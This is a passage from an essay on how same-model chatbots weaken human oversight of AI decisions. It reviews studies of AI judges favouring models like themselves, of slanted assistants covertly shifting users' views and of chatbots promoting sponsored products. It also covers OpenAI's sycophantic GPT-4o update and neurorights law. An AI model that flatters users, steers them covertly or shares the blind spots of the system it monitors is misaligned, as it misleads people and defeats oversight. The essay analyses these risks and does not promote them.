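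In an invented example, half the claims at the benefits agency are easy and half are hard. The system errs on 5% of the easy claims and 35% of the hard ones. The officer misses 10% of its errors on easy claims and 50% on hard ones. In total, 9% of claims end in an uncaught error. Easy claims contribute 0.25 percentage points (half of 5% × 10%) and hard claims contribute 8.75 (half of 35% × 50%). Multiplying the system's average error rate (20%) by the officer's average miss rate (30%) gives only 6%. The 3-point difference is the covariance between the two rates.

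Now suppose the officer consults a chatbot that runs on the same model as the system. On hard claims, the chatbot tends to repeat the system's mistake, which reassures her, and she misses 80% of the errors instead of 50%. Uncaught errors rise to 14.25% of all claims. She now catches about 29% of the system's errors, down from 55%.

| The officer's help | Misses on easy claims | Misses on hard claims | Claims with an uncaught error |
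|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Same model as the system | 10% | 80% | 14.25% |
| Same model, and she misses nothing on easy claims | 0% | 80% | 14% |
| A tool that is good at the hard claims | 10% | 30% | 5.5% |

The third row shows how such a chatbot could seem useful while doing damage. If it made her perfect on easy claims, she would see it catch errors there, but the total would hardly change.

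The reasoning comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, the versions would rarely fail at the same time, making a majority vote among them very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, leaving aside inputs that practically never occur. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will tend to fail on the same ones even if the programmers never speak to each other. Their model covers versions from the same pool of programmers. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to versions made by different methods, and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely.

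Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of 48 such programs on a million inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

A human reviewer complicates the calculation because she reacts to what she sees. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this kind of analysis to people who read mammograms with a tool that marks suspicious areas. They warn against using a reader's error rate without the tool to predict how the reader and tool will perform together, since the tool's marks may change how she reads. The formula still holds, but *m* has to be her miss rate under her actual working conditions. That is why the officer's miss rate changes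 in the table when she starts using a chatbot.

Strigini and colleagues also give a numerical example, with invented but realistic figures, in which a reader misses 40% of the difficult cancers that the tool marks and 90% of those it doesn't. Making the tool ten times less likely to fail on easy cases lowers the share of missed cancers from 18.9% to only 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases, which make up a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%.

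### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The officer's 80% miss rate is an assumption. It is plausible only if a model tends to approve mistakes like its own, and there is evidence that AI judges do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the mistakes of different language models overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most such agreement possible. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

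The researchers then had nine AI models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

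Using a model from another company may not be enough to avoid this. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. One possible reason, which Ghanem (2026) points to in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is that different companies train their models on overlapping public data. For software, he recommends adding checks of another kind, such as formal proofs and fixed rule-based tools. The benefits agency could similarly use a simple program to flag every claim whose file contains a hospital letter dated close to a missed appointment.

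These findings have limits. Goel and colleagues measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the 130 models are older than those in use in late 2026. They found correlations but did not show that making a model less similar would make it a better judge. Their AI judges also worked alone, whereas the officer can disagree with her chatbot.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI adviser can make a human-AI pair safer, because people miss things when they are tired or distracted, and the adviser's errors have little to do with that. The last row of the table shows the kind of gain this would bring. But the argument concerns one person and one AI, whereas the officer is dealing with two AIs. A chatbot could make up for her lapses of attention and still share the blind spots of the system she is supposed to check.

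If the chatbot endorses the system's recommendation, she may also read too much into the agreement, because two sources seem to have reached the same conclusion. Economists call it "correlation neglect" when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake with an AI's advice, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that she can end up less accurate than if she had worked alone. When the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make matters worse, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never lose accuracy from the advice, but the officer can allow for it only if she knows that the two products share a model.

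### Asking an agent to check its own work

Some people already use the same AI to do the work and to check it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a whole task rather than answer a single question. It began with interviews of 12 regular AI users.

Several fact-checkers described paying less attention as the AI proved reliable. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some knew they were paying less attention, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others said they might not notice when they were busy.

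In the experiment that followed, 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In a third of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Usable results came from 71 of these tasks. Although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they left the defect in place in 43 of the 71. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

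In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the automatic checks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program that was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To find the defect, participants had to work out what could go wrong in that particular task. In five cases, they produced a result that exposed the defect but failed to recognise it.

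Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The gain from programming skill fits the DeepMind result, in which raters improved as they practised checking facts.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the drop may be exaggerated. If the drop is real, people overseeing a reliable system may miss many of its defects, because long runs of correct outputs separate the failures.

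Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests for it. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can look like verification without adding any independent judgment. The researchers observed this practice but did not test its effect. They also planted the defects themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent is especially likely to overlook its own mistakes.

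### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies measures what happens when an overseer's private assistant runs on the model she oversees. The DeepMind study came close, but it did not give raters an unrelated assistant for comparison. Goel and colleagues compared similar and dissimilar models, but no person made the final decision. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) lists the comparison between same-model and different-model reviewers as a question for future research, and warns against assuming without evidence that a different model provides independence.

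The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly give overseers no assistant, one running on the system's own model, or an equally accurate one running on an unrelated model, and count how many of the system's real errors each group missed. For such tests, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by her miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the reviewer and the system tend to fail together. Researchers would also have to report the miss rates themselves, because the ratio can stay almost the same while many more errors go uncaught. In the invented example, it is 1.5 when the officer works alone and only about 1.6 when she uses the same model, although uncaught errors rise by more than half. The chatbot makes her miss more errors of every kind on hard claims, so both rates in the ratio go up.

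An agency could run a rough version of the test without any overseers. It could collect past claims in which an appeal overturned the system's recommendation, and ask the chatbot about each one without revealing the appeal's outcome. Appeals reveal only some of the system's errors, and an officer might not follow the chatbot's answer. But if the chatbot endorsed most of the wrong recommendations, the agency would know that the chatbot was a poor source of second opinions.

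## When the provider decides which way the answers lean

The AI fact-checker misled people by accident, but a provider can also deliberately shape a chatbot's answers so that users lean towards a particular view, product or action. This is what "steering" means here. One hidden sentence telling the benefits officer's chatbot to give official recommendations the benefit of the doubt could slant every summary and letter it drafts for her, even if each fact in them was correct.

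### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first showed that a slanted writing tool can change what its users think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of the participants had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for one side.

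People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

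Members of the same team have since run two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as lead author. Dolan (2026) describes the work in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. A second group could press tab to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions as they wrote. Everyone then gave their opinion of the tests in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

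On a scale from 1 (a firm no) to 5 (a firm yes), people who had the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information cannot explain the whole shift. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of people who had the suggestions but accepted none of them.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, to see how far each person's opinion moved. Those who had slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the AI's position, while those without suggestions did not move.

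About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers expected a warning to help, so they told some participants that the AI was biased before they wrote, and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift, said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

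The experiments did not test why opinions moved or whether the change lasted. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI suggestions switch from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's. This could explain why even people who accepted no suggestions changed their minds, since they had still spent their time considering the AI's points. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

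The benefits officer does the reverse when she has her chatbot draft the reasons for a decision and then edits them. If the drafts favour the system's recommendation, editing them may persuade her to accept it. Her opinion of a case may be harder to change than an opinion about fracking, but only if she reads the file, which contains evidence that could contradict the draft.

### Slanted conversations

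An officer may also talk a decision through with her chatbot. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of a slant in such conversations. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each person talked to a version of GPT-3.5 made liberal, conservative or neutral by hidden text.

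In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

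The three versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. Someone who checked every statement for errors could easily miss this kind of slant, because it lies in which considerations the chatbot brings up.

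About 54% of the people who had a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them. The sample may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons, which is weak evidence that education might help.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

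Many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared this tactic with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Their study, later published in *Science*, covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side in the average version of the experiment. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

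The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| What changed | Added persuasion, in points | Facts about the user needed, beyond the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaced its August 2024 version | 3.5 | None |
| A second model picked the reply most likely to persuade | 2.3 in open models, 0.6 in commercial ones | None |
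| Instructions told the model to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 | None |
| The model had ten times as much computing power behind its training | 1.6 | None |
| The model tailored its arguments to the individual | 0.4 | Opinions and reasons, sometimes also age, gender and party |

These figures come from different comparisons, so they can be compared only roughly. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size. They differed in post-training, the stage when a company shapes how a model responds, after the model has learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI had not trained the newer version for this experiment, but it was still considerably more persuasive than the older one. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower.

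Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring replies to each person: adding the person's opinion and reasons to the model's instructions, training models on conversations that came with personal details, and using those details to choose each reply. No method increased persuasion by as much as one point. So a provider can strongly influence people without holding any data about them beyond what they type.

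Personal data might still matter more than this result suggests. A chatbot adapts to the objections a person raises, which is a kind of tailoring, and the experiment used few personal facts compared with what a year of stored conversations would contain. The participants were also paid, and fewer people may sit through a political argument with a chatbot in their own time. The officer has less choice, because discussing cases is part of her job.

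The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more convincing. An overseer has little chance of checking 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

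### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in post-training, in which OpenAI scores a model's replies using several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring replies. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, recent data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users can give higher ratings to replies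 that agree with them, much as users in Anthropic's study often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their judgment.

The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were positive. Asking users what they liked had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

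The release began on Thursday, 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Over the weekend OpenAI monitored how people were using the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. (It has since retired GPT-4o altogether.)

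ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently. An overseer who used ChatGPT that weekend to test a suspicion about a claimant might have received eager agreement, with no sign that the model had changed since Wednesday. OpenAI's account shows that a provider can unintentionally change how a model responds to hundreds of millions of people, and can change it again overnight with a new hidden instruction, though it does not measure how the update affected anyone's decisions.

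Someone inside a provider can also change those instructions without permission. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives providers a reason to steer people on purpose. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and less than 200 days later they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The same article presents the ads as a way to pay for free access. By 21 October they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear in the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding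 the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026). An officer who started using ChatGPT on her own initiative may well be using one of those versions.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that separate systems select the ads and write the replies, so a delay in one does not hold up the other. But the advertising system reads the conversation. It turns the text into searches for matching ads, and a language model infers what the user wants and suggests candidates. An auction then helps decide which ads appear, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

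This separation stops an individual ad from entering the answer, but OpenAI also trains and instructs the model that writes the answers. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether commercial interests affected the training or instructions. Data law also applies differently to the two kinds of influence, because choosing an ad to suit a conversation involves processing what the user wrote, whereas an instruction to speak well of one company's products could be the same for everybody.

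Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of such an instruction. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

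| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

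Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels and a warning raised this score but did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference either. The instruction to persuade did make a significant difference, and all five models followed it with similar success. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ads in ChatGPT should work more like those in the first two rows. But a provider could switch to the approach in the third row by adding a few lines of hidden text.

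The chatbots praised the sponsored books and tied them to what the person had asked for. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more. A benefits chatbot could steer in the same way, by mentioning the hospital letter in half a sentence and describing the missed appointment in full.

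Participants seemed to want the books they had chosen. Those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others when offered a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The experiments involved a single session and a cheap product, so they may overstate the effect on purchases people think hard about. They may also understate what a real advertiser could achieve, because the sponsored books were selected at random and many would not have suited the participant.

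### Newspapers, teachers and search engines also steer

Editors decide what goes on the front page, teachers decide what to assign, and search engines rank their results, so a reader might reasonably ask why a chatbot's slant should cause more concern than theirs.

Part of this objection is correct. Older media can influence people a great deal. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of the television channel Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word AI-written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Providers also cannot offer a perfectly neutral chatbot as an alternative. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

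A search company can also change its rankings overnight, so speed does not set chatbots apart either. Long before AI, newspapers could sway readers without using personal data.

An ordinary search engine can put a sponsored result first, but it cannot dissuade the user from choosing the others. In the book experiment, it therefore had far less influence than a chatbot instructed to persuade. That search engine returned a page of links, and one that writes its own answers could presumably persuade users as the chatbot did.

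A writing assistant also puts its slant into the user's own work, whereas a newspaper reader has to find her own words to repeat an argument. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the same arguments had more effect as suggestions while people wrote their essays than as a list they read beforehand. The officer gets such suggestions while writing an official decision that carries her name.

A newspaper or a teacher may shape the officer's general views, but a chatbot can influence every decision she makes. If her colleagues use the same service, its slant and any change to that slant affect their decisions too. A supervisor who compares their work may be reassured that they all agree, although the agreement came from the provider.

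A newspaper's slant is easier to prove than a chatbot's. Everyone who buys an edition gets the same text, so a rival can quote it and a court can read it. A chatbot gives its answers in private and words them differently each time. To show that it leans one way, someone has to ask it the same questions many times, and the provider may change the model before they finish. Societies have mostly dealt with slanted newspapers through competition, criticism and press law, which all depend on outsiders being able to see what the paper printed.

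## The proposed rights over one's own mind

Press law and advertising rules deal with what companies publish. Some lawyers and philosophers focus on the reader instead, and propose that each person should have rights over her own mind. If such rights covered a chatbot's hidden instructions, the benefits officer could object to a slant without first proving that any sentence was false.

### From drug laws to brain devices

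The oldest of these proposals, cognitive liberty, came out of opposition to drug laws. The American lawyer Richard Glen Boire, who ran a society devoted to cognitive liberty, argued in his announcement *Introducing The Alchemind Society* that laws against psychedelics and marijuana violate the core of what it means to be free.

In October 2002, Wrye Sententia, who directed the society's Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, took the idea to the President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body. She proposed two principles (transcript of the *Seventh Meeting*, 2002): nobody should be forced to use drugs or "mind technologies", and nobody should be banned from using them or punished for it, as long as they do not endanger others. Sententia's *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004) then applied cognitive liberty to new technologies for improving cognition.

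Read broadly, the first principle would let the benefits officer refuse a chatbot that her agency tried to impose, and the second would let her keep one that the agency wanted to take away to protect her judgment. The second result is awkward for oversight, but the proviso about endangering others would probably allow the agency to restrict her use of the chatbot, because her mistakes can leave a claimant without income. Sententia also explained the first principle in terms of technologies that "directly interact with the brain", which a chatbot does not do.

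### Four rights, and a list of five

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, included cognitive liberty in a set of four rights. Their concern was neurotechnology, devices that record or alter brain activity, such as headsets that pick up electrical signals through the scalp and electrodes that surgeons implant to treat Parkinson's disease. They expected brain science to require changes in rights similar to those made once scientists could read people's genes. International declarations in 1997 and 2003 had adapted old rights to genetics and recognised new ones, such as a right not to know one's own genetic information.

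| Right | What it forbids | Why it misses a hidden instruction in the officer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Forcing someone to use neurotechnology | The chatbot is not neurotechnology, and she chose to use it |
| Mental privacy | Gaining access to someone's brain data, or spreading it, without a legitimate reason | The instruction needs no data about her |
| Mental integrity | Harming someone by manipulating their neural signals without consent | The chatbot influences her through text |
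| Psychological continuity | Using neurotechnology to alter someone's identity, or their habitual thoughts and choices, without consent | Again there is no neurotechnology, and one slanted summary does not change who she is |

Their version of cognitive liberty covers only the freedom to refuse, so it is narrower than Sententia's. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) later extended mental privacy to inferences about a person's mind from other data, such as behaviour. That would cover a provider that worked out from the officer's messages that she was tired and easily persuaded, but not an instruction that was the same for every user.

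About six months after Ienca and Andorno's paper, 25 researchers led by Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering called in *Nature* for international treaties to protect "neurorights". The Neurorights Initiative, which grew out of Yuste's advocacy, later campaigned for a list of five. Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, quotes its wording:

- Personal identity: technology must not disrupt a person's sense of self.
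- Free will: people should have "ultimate control" over their decisions, without unknown manipulation by neurotechnologies.
- Mental privacy: neural data should stay private, under strict rules on its sale and use.
- Equal access to mental augmentation: guidelines should make mental enhancement available fairly.
- Protection from algorithmic bias: developers should routinely counter bias in machine learning.

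The right to free will comes closest to the officer's problem, because a hidden instruction could well be an unknown manipulation, but its wording limits it to neurotechnologies. The right against algorithmic bias has no such limit and could apply to both AI systems she works with. However, it would mainly help claimants whom a system treats unfairly rather than protect her ability to notice the unfairness.

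### Three conditions for violating mental integrity

Mental integrity is the only one of the four rights for which Ienca and Andorno give an explicit test. An action threatens it if the action meets three conditions:

1. It involves direct access to, and manipulation of, neural signals.
2. The person has not given informed consent.
3. It results in physical or psychological harm.

Suppose the provider has instructed the officer's chatbot to give official recommendations the benefit of the doubt, so its summary plays down the hospital letter. This influence fails the first condition because the words reach her brain through her eyes, as a newspaper's would. That might change if the chatbot were literally part of her mind, as the extended mind thesis allows. The influence arguably meets the second condition because she agreed to use a chatbot but didn't know about the instruction.

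The third condition is also a problem. The officer may feel well, and even more confident than before, as Shaw and Nave's participants did. The claimant loses his income, but the chatbot did nothing to his mind. A right over one's own mind protects the person who does the thinking, while oversight is meant to protect the people her decisions affect.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, uses a wider idea of harm that includes both mental suffering and "functional" harm, meaning a dysfunction or incapacity in someone's mental abilities. A single bad decision would not be enough, but if a year of using the chatbot left the officer unable to recognise a bad recommendation, she would have suffered functional harm even if she felt fine.

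The right to psychological continuity can be violated without harm. Ienca and Andorno give the example of subliminal advertising, which uses stimuli that people cannot consciously register. They suggest that the right could address advertising designed to get past people's "rational defenses". Such advertising reaches the brain through the senses, so in this example they seem to let the right cover indirect influence. A chatbot that covertly promotes a product is fairly similar.

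The proposed right would protect a person's identity and the coherence of her behaviour. Choosing a different e-book or becoming slightly more favourable to standardised testing does little damage to either. Years of slanted advice might change an officer's habitual judgments, but the experiments on slanted chatbots were too short to show whether this would happen.

Ienca and Andorno knew that people could manipulate minds without electrodes. They focused on neurotechnology partly because older methods, such as hypnosis and psychoactive drugs, were often unreliable and imprecise. That judgment was reasonable in 2017, but the evidence on chatbots has weakened it. In the e-book experiments, for example, a few lines of hidden text made a chatbot far more persuasive than a search page.

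### From directness to control

Bublitz and his co-author Merkel had already explained why directness might matter. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) reports that they call an influence indirect if it comes through the senses and passes through a person's psychological processes. A direct influence, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route. People usually have more control over indirect influences because they can, for example, question what they read. Subliminal messages also come through the senses, but people have less control over them than over messages they notice.

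On this account, directness matters only as a sign that the person lacks control, and an unreliable one. The philosopher Neil Levy objects that indirect influences also often bypass people's reasoning, and that they cause far more harm and injustice overall. Another philosopher, Thomas Douglas, uses the term "by-passing influences" for influences, direct or indirect, that do not engage a person's autonomous, rational thought. He also proposes excluding trivial cases with a threshold based on how many mental states an influence affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is.

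*The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with three ways of making someone believe that the Earth is flat. In the first, a speaker argues for it. In the second, a device stimulates the listener's auditory cortex so that she hears the same argument without any sound. In the third, a device stimulates her brain so that she comes to believe it without hearing any argument.

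The second and third methods are both direct, but only the third prevents her from assessing the claim. Zohny and colleagues conclude that the deciding factor is whether the person can still check an influence against her other beliefs and values. Their standard does not require complete control over one's thoughts, which nobody has, since most thoughts arise without anyone choosing them.

### Does slanted advice bypass reasoning?

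The officer's chatbot looks like the first case. It gives her reasons in plain sentences, and she can doubt them, ask for more or open the file. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, so they evidently had some chance to reason about what they read.

However, good reasoning also depends on the facts a person has. Zohny and colleagues compare the mind to a factory whose owner cannot control each product but does choose the raw materials. If outsiders start choosing the materials, she loses an important kind of control, even though the machines run as before. The officer loses this control when a summary plays down page 40, and may then reason flawlessly and still stop the sick man's payments.

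Zohny and colleagues do not build their final account on this comparison, because conversations, books and upbringing also supply the mind's raw materials, and a right against all such influence would make ordinary life impossible. But rejecting that right leaves a gap, because leaving things out of a summary is one of the simplest ways to steer an overseer and need not bypass her reasoning.

The writing experiments offer better evidence of bypassing, because warning people about the assistant's bias did not protect their opinions. If people could filter out the influence by thinking about it, a warning should have helped. But they may also have read the suggested arguments and found some of them convincing. A warning might not prevent that, because people can know that an assistant is biased without knowing which counterarguments it has left out.

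Zohny and colleagues add a further requirement that makes their account even less useful to the officer. To distinguish mental integrity from autonomy in general, they limit it to influences that bypass reasoning and reliably make people feel alienated from their own mental states. Some patients with brain implants report this feeling, and a few of the Claude users in Anthropic's study described something like it when they came back to say "it wasn't me". But most people whom a chatbot had talked into buying a sponsored book wanted to keep it, even after learning it was sponsored. An officer who thinks she reached a decision herself will not feel alienated from it, so the most successful steering would be the least likely to count as a violation of her mental integrity.

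### What clicking "accept" consents to

Under Ienca and Andorno's second condition, informed consent rules out a violation, so a provider could reply that the officer consented by opening the chatbot, agreeing to its terms and clicking "accept" on the draft letter.

Ligthart thinks people consent, at least implicitly, to much everyday influence. Someone who chooses to read the news, or keeps listening to an argument, accepts that it may change her mind. But his reasoning depends on people being aware of the influence. By clicking "accept", the officer agrees to use the chatbot's words, and perhaps to let its visible arguments sway her, but she does not agree to an instruction she has never heard of. The click counts even less as consent if she has no time to read the draft, or if her agency requires her to use the chatbot.

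The provider could remove this objection by telling her that the assistant gives official recommendations the benefit of the doubt. Her consent would then be better informed, but her judgment might be no better protected, because a warning and labels made little difference in the book experiment.

Zohny and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from medicine. A patient with Parkinson's disease may sensibly accept an implant that relieves her symptoms but makes some of her thoughts feel alien. She can consent to this and still lose something. Cassinadri treats such consent as a waiver: the patient gives up part of her protection in return for the treatment. He tentatively holds that nobody can waive the basic capacity to control one's own mind.

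An officer who lets a chatbot decide forty claims has not lost that capacity, because she can stop using it and read the next file herself. On Cassinadri's view, she could probably waive her right for the afternoon if she knew what she was agreeing to. But the claimants have not agreed, and the officer's right over her own mind gives them no say in whether she waives it.

### The case against new rights

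Bublitz has long defended cognitive liberty as a legal principle, but he wants lobbying for Yuste's five rights to stop. He thinks that each new human right needs a strong justification because human rights limit what democratic majorities may decide, and that too many would devalue the rest. The Initiative reasoned that a declaration from 1948 has no provisions for technologies its drafters could not imagine. Bublitz replies that human rights are worded generally so that courts can apply them to unforeseen cases.

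He also finds most of the proposed rights too vague to enforce. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has "ultimate control" over a decision, and he does not want to bring that dispute into the law. He sees no reason why brain-scan data should need a separate legal framework when search histories and phone locations can be just as revealing. He calls the tendency to treat anything involving the brain as a special case "neuroexceptionalism".

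The officer's chatbot supports this last objection, since it can influence her judgment without any device that touches or measures her brain. Bublitz mentions a possible right to human oversight among the AI issues that Yuste's list leaves out, and that right might be more useful to the claimant than any of the five rights on the list.

Ienca and Andorno anticipated the charge of rights inflation. They cite the lawyer Philip Alston, who holds that a new human right should reflect a fundamental value, be able to win very wide international agreement and be precise enough to create identifiable duties, and they argue that their four rights meet these criteria. Their right to mental integrity is more precise than a right to free will, but much of that precision comes from the condition that excludes chatbots.

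Bublitz concedes that separating a specific right from a general one can be useful if there are compelling reasons. He also thinks lawmakers might consider a right against manipulation, because existing protections may be unsystematic. But someone would first need a theory of which influences count as manipulation, and the selective summary shows how hard that would be.

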